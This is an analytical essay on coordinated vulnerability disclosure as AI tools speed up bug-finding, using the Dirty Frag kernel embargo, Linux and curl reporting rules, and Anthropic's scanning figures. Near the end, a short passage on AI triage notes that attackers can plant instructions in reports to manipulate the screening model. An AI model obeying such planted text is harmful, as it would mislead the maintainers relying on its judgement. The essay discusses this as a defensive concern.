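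The early bunching also suggests that a single rate is the wrong model. Some of it occurs because people stop reporting a flaw once the vendor has fixed it, but flaws also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose that one flaw in ten is easy, with a 50% chance each month that somebody else finds it, and that the rest follow RAND's 5.7% a year. A vendor that receives a second report in the first month can then be 92% sure that the flaw is easy, and the probability that yet another party will find it within the next 60 days is about 69%. If no second report arrives, the chance that the flaw is easy drops from 10% to 5%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for any such mixture. A vendor can use duplicate reports to identify which embargoes are likely to fail soon, but a rule that gives every flaw the same 90 days makes no use of that information.

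### Many people with the same tool

AI could raise the rediscovery rate just by adding more searchers, but that effect is modest. If three times as many equally skilled people search independently, the rate triples, and RAND's figure of 1.4% over 90 days becomes about 4%.

Two people who independently give the same model the same source code are likely to get overlapping lists of flaws. Ablon and Bogart wrote in 2017 that researchers using the same techniques could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. When researchers share tools, how long a flaw stays secret depends mainly on whether a popular model can find it, and has little to do with how hard it is for a human expert to find.

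Most of the evidence from 2026 consists of reports from people who handle flaws. In April the security analyst Himanshu Anand told an online shop about a flaw that let customers check out for zero dollars, and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, a staff member who sorted such reports told Anand that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, waves of nearly identical reports follow within days. Anand asked how many people find a flaw like this and don't report it. Examples like this get attention because they are extreme, so they can't establish an average rediscovery rate, but this one shows that the rate for some flaws is now far higher than any in the older studies.

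The organisations with the largest collections of flaws have the most to lose from rediscovery. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, expects other researchers with AI tools to find many of the flaws that Anthropic's models have turned up before Anthropic reports them. More than 21,000 of Anthropic's 23,019 candidates were still waiting when VulnCheck made its calculation. If all of them were real, RAND's rate would mean about 300 rediscoveries in 90 days, and 20% a month would mean about 10,000. Many candidates will turn out not to be real, which lowers both numbers by the same proportion. Anthropic's headline figures can't show which rate is closer, because the "true positive rate", as defined in the glossary of Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), includes duplicates, so a finding can count as confirmed even if somebody else reported it first.

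### Dirty Frag

The best-documented failure of an embargo in 2026 involved two flaws in the Linux kernel's networking code, together known as Dirty Frag, which let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April and, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), sent patches to the networking developers' public mailing list. Anyone could read the proposed fixes, although Kim did not say there how serious the flaws were.

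On 7 May Kim gave the details to a private list where Linux distributions (the organisations that package the kernel for users) coordinate their updates. Its members agreed to a five-day embargo, on the understanding that Kim would publish everything if somebody else published first. Somebody else published that same day, and Kim then released the full description and a working exploit with the distributions' consent. No distribution had a patch ready, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft's security team confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

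Accounts of what went wrong differ. The Decoder attributed the leak to third parties who had independently discovered the same class of flaw, which would make this a case of rediscovery. The news site The Record quoted Kim as writing that an unrelated third party had "independently published the exploit", and added that nobody knew who it was.

The third party had already come forward on 7 May. A researcher using the name SiCk (2026) explained how the exploit came about in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a message to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Brad Spengler, another security researcher, had remarked publicly that the fix looked related to Copy Fail, a kernel flaw disclosed shortly before. SiCk read the fix's public code, recognised what an attacker could do on machines without it, and wrote the exploit. SiCk had no contact with anyone inside the embargo,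 didn't know that Kim planned to publish on 12 May, and hadn't seen Kim's description or exploit.

This is SiCk's own account, but there are good reasons to believe it. The fix was public before the exploit appeared, and the exploit's page credited Kim and a second researcher with the discovery, which someone who had found the flaw alone would be unlikely to do. Sam James of the Gentoo distribution replied the next day, thanking SiCk for correcting the record. James (2026) had seen several people confused on this point, and added that people now go quickly from fixes to exploits. Kim's wording is also compatible with SiCk's account, since SiCk published independently without having discovered the flaw independently. The account covers only one of the exploits in circulation, so another may have had a different origin.

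Dirty Frag does include a real rediscovery, though it did not break the embargo. A timeline from Reconix shows that Kuan-Ting Chen reported one of the two flaws to the kernel's security team, with a reproducer, nine hours after Kim. Chen also wrote the version of the fix that the maintainers eventually adopted. Nine hours is a very short gap compared with those in the older studies. AI may not be the whole explanation, because Copy Fail had just drawn attention to that part of the kernel. The Record reported that Theori, which found Copy Fail with its own AI tools, said its scans had found more flaws nearby. When one flaw becomes public, the rediscovery rate for nearby flaws probably jumps, whatever tools people use.

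The embargo could never have protected users for long, because patches had been visible for more than a week by the time the distributions heard of the flaws. The kernel's rules made such a gap likely. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* advises reporters not to contact the distributions' list until the maintainers have accepted a fix. The kernel's security team also counts an embargo from the day a fix is available, while the distributions count it from the first message to their list.

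This episode involved two disclosure customs, and neither worked. The first, coordinated disclosure, keeps a flaw private for a long period. The second is common in Linux, where many developers treat a security flaw like any other bug. They fix it in the open as quickly as they can, don't mention that it matters for security, and hope that nobody picks it out from thousands of other changes before users have updated. AI makes this less likely to work because a model can examine every change for very little money, and so many changes now repair security flaws that a search finds one more often. Long embargoes protect users less now that rediscovery is more common, and they also limit who may help with the repair and make it seem less urgent than it is.

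One option is to keep embargoes but make them very short, and to shorten them further as AI helps developers write and test fixes faster. This suits a well-staffed project better than a lone volunteer. It also would not have helped with Dirty Frag, whose embargo lasted less than a day. The fix was already public, and the attempt to keep its meaning secret failed.

### The Linux kernel's answer

The kernel's developers went further in May 2026 and gave up secrecy for most bugs found by AI. Until then, they had told people in their guide to report security bugs privately. The maintainers could hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases, so that others could prepare to install it. The guide already had an exception for bugs that were "trivial to discover", such as those anyone could find by running a widely available scanning tool. The developers had treated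 syzbot's findings similarly for years.

The new rule extended that exception to bugs found with AI assistance. Under the revised Linux kernel documentation, anyone who finds such a bug "must treat it as public". The stated reason is that, in the security team's experience, these bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". The public report should mention that a reproducer exists but not include it, so that maintainers can ask for it privately.

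The rule went through many small edits over the next six months, and the instructions began to conflict. A September version had one passage that sent the report itself to a public list and another that sent only the patch there and kept the report and reproducer for the maintainers. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel developer, cleaned up the instructions in a series of 14 patches that the project's leader, Linus Torvalds, merged in late November.

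Under the new rules, described in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), the fix and a description of the bug go through the public patch process, without details of how to exploit it. The report and the reproducer go to the maintainers privately, with a pointer to the public patch. According to the guide, secrecy "would protect nobody" and would only delay the repair. The guide also promises reporters that nobody will blame them for following the procedure, which matters to researchers who have spent years hearing that early publication is irresponsible.

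Making the patch the public part is an improvement. A public patch informs attackers, as a report without a fix does, but it also gives users something to install once their distribution has packaged it. Posting the patch publicly also improves it. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, explains that several kernel teams run automatic tests on patches posted to the public lists, and that an automated reviewer called Sashiko also reviews them. A patch sent privately misses these checks, and the maintainers have to post it publicly later anyway.

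How much the rule harms users depends on how many AI-found bugs are reported more than once and how far apart those reports come. The evidence on both is thin, and the security team has not published counts. Maintainers naturally remember a bug that three people reported on one day better than twenty that were each reported once. If most AI-found kernel bugs are rediscovered within a day, an embargo is worthless for them and the rule is plainly right. If the rate is nearer 20% a month, "would protect nobody" is an exaggeration, since most of those bugs would have stayed secret through a seven-day embargo. The harm would still be small, because the old rules delayed a finished fix by only a week or two.

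The other uncertainty is how much withholding the reproducer helps. SiCk wrote the Dirty Frag exploit from the fix alone. Withholding the reproducer probably stops careless attackers who would have run somebody else's code and delays other attackers, though by less as models get better at reading patches. The distributions lose their head start for every bug under the rule, because they learn of the fix when attackers do.

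The rule is also hard to apply as written, because it depends on how the reporter found the bug. A researcher who wants an embargo can keep quiet about using AI, and a maintainer has no reliable way to check. As AI assistance becomes normal, the exception will cover nearly every report. A test based on the bug itself, such as whether a common model finds it again in a few attempts, would be closer to what the developers care about. But it would take time and money on each report, and they have little of either to spare.

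### Maintainers argue it out

Jeremy Stanley had suggested this before the kernel's developers did. On 28 April, a day before Kim's first report, Stanley asked the oss-security list what to do about the "deluge" of AI-assisted reports reaching the projects for which Stanley coordinates security work. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to drop embargoes for such flaws.

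Stanley also worried that AI models could leak secrets. Maintainers were using public AI services to write patches and advisories for flaws still under embargo, and if new models were trained on what users type, one might reveal a flaw to a later user. Colleagues reassured Stanley that some business licences forbid such training, and that new data took about six months to reach a public model, while Stanley's projects keep flaws secret for at most 90 days. Stanley doubted that every service would remain that slow. For now, there is much stronger evidence for the danger of rediscovery by people running the same search than for the danger of leakage through training.

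The stronger reasons for openness concerned the workload. In a follow-up, Stanley wrote that handling so many reports in private was causing more accidents, which broke embargoes before distributions had enough warning. If a project made reports public on arrival, a much wider group could help with the repairs, instead of a few overworked coordinators. These arguments don't require a high rediscovery rate. An embargo that a project can't reliably keep offers little protection even if nobody else is searching, and if more helpers get the fix out enough days sooner, publication can be the better choice under the calculation above.

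Lucas Holt raised the problem of small projects that nobody else is searching, which is the most important limit on the case for openness. Thousands of people aim AI tools at the Linux kernel, but perhaps only one person ever aims one at an obscure library. For that library, r may be no higher than in RAND's data, and publication would give attackers a flaw they would probably not have found. There may also be no wider community to help with the repair. Holt asked that people who do go public at least have their AI write a possible patch, so as not to "just drop work on a random person", and Stanley agreed.

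The kernel's guide reaches the opposite conclusion about obscure code. It allows public reports about files that have a single maintainer and haven't changed for a year, on the grounds that such code, often a driver for very old hardware, has practically no users left. That is reasonable for a driver, but it would be a bad rule for the image library in our earlier example, which might have one maintainer and no recent changes but still be part of a browser and two brands of phone. An embargo is most useful when a program has many users but few people searching it for flaws.

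One of Stanley's colleagues also objected that AI services are slow and expensive, so saying anyone could repeat a finding amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. The objection was fair in April 2026 for searches that cost thousands of dollars. It is weaker for popular projects, where many people are willing to spend the money, and it will weaken further as prices fall.

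By 20 May Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, had told the list that other maintainers seemed to share Stanley's view. Coopersmith cited the maintainers of the kernel and of three widely used programs that run the domain name system, the internet's address book.

ROI AI (2026), a vendor that wrote from its sales address, opposed publication most bluntly, calling it "absurd". It argued that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, while public ones put them under time pressure and help attackers. It also doubted that duplicates were common, because it had sent a dozen or so reports to one major project and nobody there had called any of them a duplicate.

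A dozen reports are far too few to show this. Even if each had a 12.7% chance of being a duplicate, as in the study by Herr and colleagues, all twelve would be new about one time in five. The project's silence is even weaker evidence because, as Bachmeyer (2026) pointed out in reply, many maintainers now discard AI-written reports without answering. But the vendor is right that publication helps any attacker who had not already found the flaw and puts maintainers under pressure. This main point doesn't depend on the vendor's statistics or its sales interest.

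Bachmeyer answered that secrecy has drawbacks too, and that these can also delay the patch. Whether secrecy is still justified depends on who else is running the same tool. An honest person who finds the flaw will send the maintainer a duplicate report, but a malicious one will attack users while the maintainer is still keeping the flaw secret. Both sides thought that duplicate reports should affect what maintainers do next. The vendor thought they helped show which flaws to fix first, while Bachmeyer thought they might be a reason to end the embargo and hurry.

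That suggests a better rule than either extreme. A project could start with private reports and go public once a second party finds the same flaw, or start in public if its code is already being heavily searched for flaws. This would preserve secrecy for Holt's small projects, where it still works. The rule's weakness is that maintainers only learn of a rediscovery if the finder reports it. If attackers search a project more eagerly than researchers do, its maintainers might never get the second report that would prompt them to go public.

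### Whether the flaws will run out

High rediscovery rates are bad for embargoes, but they may also mean that fewer flaws are left to find, so each repair leaves attackers with less to exploit. Low rates are harder to interpret. Ablon's slides in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* give two explanations for them. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, or they may be hard to find. In the first case, repairing one flaw gives users only modest protection.

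*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), an early study by Eric Rescorla, found no clear sign that mature software runs out of flaws. Each announcement of a flaw leads to attacks on people who haven't updated, so publishing flaws may do net harm if both the supply is so large that repairs barely reduce it and attackers would seldom have found the same flaws themselves. As Herr and colleagues recount, Andy Ozment challenged the second condition the same year with a count of Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, in which the company credited more than one finder for just under 8% of flaws.

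In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Stuart Schechter then challenged the first condition. They followed the heavily audited OpenBSD over seven and a half years and separated flaws in the original code from those introduced by later changes. The flaws in the original code ran out, but slowly, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a careful team can deplete the flaws in code that it mostly leaves alone, while new code keeps a fast-changing product's total from falling.

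AI speeds up the search for flaws, and a simple calculation shows the effect this could have. Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, its programmers add 50 a year, and searchers find flaws at a rate of 5% a year. The searchers find 50 a year, so the total stays the same. If the search becomes ten times as fast and the maintainers fix everything it finds, searchers find about 400 flaws in the first year and about 100 in the fifth, by which time the total has dropped to around 170. In the long run they find 50 a year again, but the program has only about 100 flaws left at any time.

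On this view, depletion begins with a huge surge in discoveries. The record growth in CVE entries during 2026 and the continuing stream of decade-old kernel bugs that Lbath and colleagues found are so far consistent with either depletion or an endless supply. A fall in discoveries in old code, while people keep searching it just as hard, would be a sign of depletion.

New flaws could postpone that fall. AI writes a growing share of new code, and if this code has as many flaws as the old, programmers may add far more than 50 a year. Repairs also create flaws. The repair for Dirty Frag accidentally opened another hole in the kernel, Fragnesia. About a week later, on 13 May 2026, Solar Designer (2026) passed on Kim's analysis of Fragnesia to the oss-security list. Within two more days, researchers had published further variants.

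The third is the arrival of better models. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The same method works for flaws. If two independent searches find 200 each and 20 are the same, the program has about 2,000 (200 × 200 / 20). But two people using the same model tend to find the same flaws, so their searches are not independent and the estimate comes out far too low. The kernel team's same-day duplicates may show that the flaws within reach of current models are running out, but they are weak evidence about the flaws that next year's models will find.

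Secrecy can also remain useful while a program's flaws are being depleted. With the faster search in the example above, the program loses more than four fifths of its flaws in five years, and the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within 90 days rises from about 1% to about 12%. A 90-day embargo would therefore still hold for nearly nine flaws in ten. The flaws that others found in that time would mostly be the ones that take attackers the least effort to find.

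## Telling real reports from false ones

Somebody has to check that a flaw exists before maintainers can fix it or decide whether to keep it secret. A person using an AI tool can produce a detailed vulnerability report in minutes at almost no cost, but the maintainer who receives it may need an hour to follow the argument, or a day to recreate the conditions it describes.

### The cost of checking

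If a check takes t hours and a share p of reports is real, maintainers spend t/p hours for each real flaw. curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Lbath and colleagues put its share of real reports at about 5% in 2025, and the share for wolfSSL, a company that makes an encryption library, at 97%. At those rates, curl's maintainers had to check about 20 reports for each real flaw, and wolfSSL's about one. If each check took a day, curl's maintainers would spend about a month of working days per real flaw. The comparison is rough, because curl's figure covers everyone who sent reports, while wolfSSL gave its figure in a post about Anthropic's scanning and may have meant only one careful sender.

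The formula assumes that real and false reports take equally long to check. If a real one takes r hours and a false one f, finding each real flaw takes r + f(1 − p)/p hours, which for curl in 2025 comes to r + 19f. Cutting the time to reject a false report from an hour to five minutes would have saved curl more than 17 hours per real flaw. At wolfSSL's 97%, the same change would save less than two minutes. Rules that make false reports easy to reject therefore save some projects a lot of time and others almost none.

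A sender can profit even when most of their reports are wrong, because the maintainers do most of the work of checking them. Suppose a project pays $500 for a confirmed flaw, and an AI tool writes a report for $2 that has a 5% chance of being right. After paying for the tool, the sender earns an average of $23 per report.

### How curl's reports changed

In 2025 curl received many reports of flaws that an AI model had made up. The project had been paying bounties through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, and at the end of January 2026 it announced that it would stop. It also moved its reports to GitHub, which its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, soon regretted. The project went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without bounties, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again*. Two weeks later he wrote in the newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026) that no reporter had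 questioned the lack of money.

The made-up reports almost vanished that spring, but by April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Stenberg said 15 to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. At that rate, curl had to check six or seven reports for each vulnerability it confirmed, which had evidently been normal before 2025.

The end of the bounty probably explains only part of this. It removed the reason to send 20 guesses in the hope that one would pay, but the number of reports didn't fall. AI models were also improving quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Linux kernel maintainers describe most of the AI-assisted reports they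 receive as solid. Both changes reached curl within a few months, so its figures can't separate their effects, but better models seem to be the larger cause.

Better reports did not reduce the work of curl's maintainers. Compared with 2025, they needed a third as many checks per vulnerability but had twice as many reports to check. They also had about six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities, each needing a fix and an advisory. In May, *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that more than one report was arriving a day and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year.

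From 26 October, curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker and to keep only high and critical ones private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below "high". Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts that this doesn't reduce the work per report, but it lets outsiders help with it. It also gives attackers somewhat more time to exploit minor flaws. The project considered dismissing low-severity reports altogether, but someone else could then issue the CVE record through the CVE Program's appeals process.

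### What counts as real

curl also joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities. They classed 36 as "just bugs", three as not even bugs and one as completely wrong. Had they followed the advice in that last report, they would have introduced the very flaw it warned about.

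So 11% of these findings were vulnerabilities, but 91% pointed to a real mistake in the code. This explains much of the difference between AI companies' and maintainers' accounts of the same kind of report. Anthropic (2026) reported on its 2 November dashboard that outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. This figure includes real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they affect code that rarely runs. The firms also gave priority to findings that looked severe.

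| Reports | Share judged real | Checks per real finding |
|---|---|---|
| All reports to curl, 2025 | about 5% | 20 |
| All reports to curl, spring 2026 | 15–16% | 6–7 |
| Anthropic's 45 findings, vulnerabilities only | 11% | 9 |
| Anthropic's 45 findings, all genuine bugs | 91% | 1.1 |
| Anthropic's findings, judged by outside firms | 94% | 1.1 |
| Reports to wolfSSL | 97% | 1.0 |

curl's 11% is partly a result of its own new rules. The maintainers had recently raised the bar for a low-severity vulnerability, because AI models kept reporting strange combinations of options that nobody uses. In ordinary reports earlier in 2026, "just a bug" had been the verdict 43% of the time, against 80% here. Stenberg judged the findings to be of high quality but far too eager to call a bug a vulnerability, and thought curl might leave the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

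Distinguishing vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs matters because a vulnerability creates much more work. It needs a CVE record and an advisory, and everybody who uses the software may have to respond. If a sender mislabels 36 real bugs as vulnerabilities, maintainers have to read each report closely enough to downgrade it.

### Real reports that arrive several times

The Linux kernel's security team has mostly had trouble with duplicates. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* relays figures from Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer who later tidied up the team's reporting rules. By March 2026 the private security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier, or 12 to 35 times as many. Most described real flaws, but people running similar tools kept reporting the same ones. The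 team spent its time pointing them to fixes that developers had merged weeks before.

Duplicate reports add to the checking time. If each real flaw is reported d times and every copy takes a full check, the checking time per distinct flaw is dt/p, where t is the time per check and p is the share of reports that are real. By May, the kernel team was seeing up to three reports of one flaw within two days, so it could need three checks per flaw even if nearly all reports were real. In practice, a second copy takes less time if the reader knows about the first. Reporters on the private list couldn't see what others had sent, which was one reason the kernel team turned to public reports.

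Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, a message to the kernel mailing list, also remarked that AI tools mostly follow the reporting instructions in a project's documentation. It may therefore help other projects to write down what counts as a security bug, because maintainers can expect many reporters' tools to apply the definition. This is one developer's impression from a few weeks of reports, but the approach is easy to try and doesn't exclude any reporters.

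### What maintainers can demand from reporters

The most common demand is that reports include proof. Google's bounty programme for open-source software and GitHub's bounty programme both began to require it in 2026, and the kernel's guide asks for a verified reproducer. Lbath and colleagues looked for evidence on this remedy and found no measured effect, so they grade the support for it as weak. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of reports from before and after such a rule.

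There are still decent reasons to expect it to work. A maintainer can reject a report within minutes if it has no reproducer, which reduces f, the largest part of the sum when most reports are false. Developers in OSS-Fuzz fixed most of the bugs they could reliably reproduce and few of the others. In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a serious flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the flaw, and curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours.

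A reproducer is weaker evidence than it used to be, though. Writing one was once the hard part of a report and so a sign of a serious reporter, but Stenberg now calls it "just a prompt or two". A reproducer also shows only that something happens, not that it is a vulnerability. The findings that curl classed as just bugs had come with reproducers. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) describes a stricter test. Independent organisations run the reproducer on the affected version, on a harmless control and, where one exists, on a fixed version, and accept it only if the affected version alone misbehaves. This would catch a "proof" that produces the same result whether or not the flaw is there, but it wouldn't show whether the flaw matters to users.

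A maintainer who insists on a working demonstration will also sometimes turn away a careful person with a correct argument. Some flaws depend on rare timing or unusual hardware, and a design mistake may be obvious from an explanation but hard to demonstrate.

Limits on new reporters are harder to defend. First-time finders received 70% of the credits in the 2026 CVE records, so a project that refused reports from strangers would have turned away many valid ones. Some of these newcomers may have had a history on a bounty platform, but the loss would still be large.

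Reputation is more useful for deciding which reports to read first. The security company Aisle has found more published curl vulnerabilities than anyone else, at least 35, and its employees have contributed dozens of code changes. Stenberg has only good things to say about working with them, so curl's maintainers have good reason to open Aisle's next report before a stranger's. A general ranking is less useful to them. When XBOW, a company with an autonomous AI agent for finding flaws, wrote in June 2025 about reaching the top of HackerOne's ranking, programmes there had judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine. That is far better than the 5% of curl's reports that were genuine that year, and it shows that AI-written reports didn't have to be bad even then, but more than a quarter of XBOW's were still not genuine.

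A deposit would make senders share the burden of their mistakes. If a project took a $20 deposit and returned it for real security flaws, someone who is right 5% of the time would lose an average of $19 per report, and someone who is right 97% of the time would lose 60 cents. The project would also have to return the deposit for ordinary bugs. Otherwise, nearly half of the people who sent reports to curl earlier in 2026 would have lost money for pointing out a genuine mistake. Even a small deposit would exclude people who can't easily send money abroad, while a large AI company would hardly notice it. For volunteers, handling the payments could easily take more time than the deposits save. Deposits are not among the 15 mitigations that Lbath and colleagues grade.

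Some senders label AI-generated reports. These labels no longer help curl sort reports, because all of the hundreds it received in the months before late October involved AI. Labels that name the model could still help maintainers recognise duplicates, and researchers need labels to measure how much of the surge comes from AI. But labelling puts honest reporters at a disadvantage where maintainers discard AI-written reports unread.

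Stenberg would settle for a first paragraph in which a human briefly explains the problem. AI-written reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines, so they take longer to check, even when the flaw is real. Under the kernel's guide, reports should likewise be concise and in plain text.

### Human review before sending

When finders check each report before sending it, the work falls on the people who decide how many to send. The large AI companies have promised to do this. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every report of a machine-found flaw before it goes out, and reports include reproduction steps or a proof of concept where possible. Anthropic writes in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* that every report "generally reflects" a finding that a human researcher has reviewed and confirmed.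 It also labels reports that come from AI.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers. Outside firms had checked 1,862 of these first. The other 3,225, or 63%, went directly to maintainers, and Anthropic's dashboard warns that they may include false positives. In a copy of the dashboard from May, Anthropic described all 1,129 direct reports as sent at the maintainers' request. The November version no longer includes that description in the count and lists maintainers' requests as one of the reasons for reporting directly. Anthropic's own staff may have checked some of the direct reports, but the public can't confirm that.

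Some maintainers have asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic recounts that three of its researchers, one after another, validated the first Firefox flaw Claude found, and that Claude had produced fifty more crashing inputs by the time they filed it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then encouraged the company to send everything in bulk without validating each finding. That was sensible for Mozilla because it has paid engineers who can run the crashing inputs themselves. OSS Scanner offers other projects the same arrangement, sending reports as soon as a scan is done. In its FAQ for the service, *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic recommends it for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service accepts mainly established projects that matter for security, so a small, overworked project is unlikely to be a member.

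Anthropic offers this shortcut because human review can't keep pace. Between 22 May and 2 November, outside firms reviewed about 27 findings a day, while Claude added about 91 candidates a day. At 27 a day, the firms would need about three years to review the candidates still waiting, even if Claude stopped searching. Meanwhile, the maintainers don't know about the real flaws in the queue, and someone else may find them. Reviewers also miss things. Anthropic says it lowered its totals in November after discovering that many findings it had reported were duplicates of others.

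Even when an expert is involved, maintainers may not agree that an issue is a vulnerability. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl's code and reported 22 issues. By the time Stenberg (2026) summarized the week in the newsletter, curl had confirmed one as a vulnerability. The engineer may not have presented all 22 as vulnerabilities, and the numbers are small, but one in 22 is no better than the five in 45 from the unreviewed scan. Human review is good at removing invented flaws, but these had already become rare at curl.

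Syed and Khan also propose tying a named person's approval to one exact version of the evidence, so that any material change to the report requires a new approval. Their software accepted all 25 valid test cases and rejected all 650 invalid ones. But they wrote the cases themselves, and the software mostly checks whether the approvals are in order, so the test can't show whether maintainers would receive better reports.

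### AI triage by the recipient

Maintainers can also have an AI system check reports before a person reads them. According to Lbath and colleagues, open-weight models could confirm vulnerabilities about as reliably as an expert by October 2026. A project therefore no longer needs access to a restricted model, though it still has to pay for the computing.

How much such a filter helps again depends on p. Suppose it passes 95% of real reports and 10% of false ones. Of 1,000 reports at curl's 2025 rate, it would pass about 143, of which 47 or 48 are real. Maintainers would need three checks per flaw instead of 20 and would lose two or three real flaws. At wolfSSL's rate, the same filter would reject 27 false reports and about 48 real ones. A project that receives mostly real reports should use AI to sort the queue or find duplicates, and leave rejection to people.

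Attackers can also hide instructions in a report to manipulate the model that screens it. Lbath and colleagues cite two discouraging results from a related task. AI systems sorting intrusion alerts missed at least 40% of the attacks in one test, and text planted in a log misled the model in another. Running the reproducer in an isolated environment is safer than letting a model judge the prose, because the result depends less on how persuasive the report is.

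AI triage would have helped curl most in 2025, when the main task was to recognise invented flaws. By late 2026, its maintainers mostly had to decide whether a real bug could harm anyone. Stenberg finds both AI systems and human reporters bad at judging this.

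## Getting flaws fixed when reports arrive in bulk

After confirming a flaw, a maintainer still has to write a fix, test it and release it. Suppose a project receives ten confirmed flaws a week and can fix eight. The backlog grows by two a week and reaches 104 after a year. If the maintainers take reports in order, they then need 13 weeks, or 91 days, to reach a new one. They miss a 90-day disclosure deadline even though they fix flaws at 80% of the rate they receive them.

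### When a backlog stops growing

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, describes flaws waiting to be fixed as a queue. The backlog B changes at the rate dB/dt = a − r, where a is the number of flaws worth fixing that arrive per day and r is the number people fix per day, which can't exceed their capacity μ. The backlog stays under control in the long run only if average arrivals are below average capacity.

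The rate at which reports arrive depends on how many undiscovered flaws the software has and how fast people search for them. If AI makes the search k times as fast, reports at first arrive k times as fast too, so a team that was using half its capacity can handle twice as many reports but no more. The rate falls again as the old flaws run out, but that can take a very long time.

In the earlier example of a program with 1,000 undiscovered flaws, a search ten times faster found about 400 in the first year and 50 a year in the long run. If the maintainers can fix 100 a year, they meet Faghani's condition, but their backlog peaks at about 580 in the fifth year and takes 18 years to clear. If they could fix 200 a year, it would peak at about 270 and clear in under six years.

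Faghani also simulated an organisation with 260 connected computer systems over 70 time steps, with flaws discovered up to ten times as fast as normal. Each system had its own supply of hidden flaws and its own capacity for fixing them, and a backlog on one system made it easier for an attacker to spread to it from neighbouring systems. When flaws were discovered eight times as fast as normal in a network with strong internal barriers, doubling the fixing capacity cut the backlog by about 60% but the damage from attacks by only a quarter. Faghani chose the parameters instead of measuring them, so these percentages are not forecasts.

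### Anthropic's reports and patches

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3. The number of reported but unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

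This comparison makes maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports were recent and patches take time. If Anthropic sent its reports at an even pace, about 1,900 were less than 90 days old on 2 November. Leaving those out raises the share patched from 12% to at most 20%. The May figure gives a firmer limit, since even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by then, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those in more than five months.

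The counts have smaller problems too. Anthropic can miss a patch that a project released without an advisory. But Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found several early entries whose patches seemed to predate Anthropic's report, in which case the report can't have caused the fix. The November total also leaves out the duplicates that Anthropic removed, so the true reporting rate was probably a little above 21 a day.

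Most of what Claude found had not reached a maintainer at all.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

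Anthropic calls human review the slowest step, but the table shows a second delay just after it. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than had gone to maintainers by that route. Some were duplicates or bugs that nobody was likely to fix, but Anthropic says many others were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity were among those waiting in May. Sending everything at once would only move the backlog to the maintainers.

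Maintainers had answered 71% of the reports, whereas only 6% of app authors answered CERT/CC. The maintainers are evidently reading the reports, so the delay comes later, when they decide what to fix and find time to do it.

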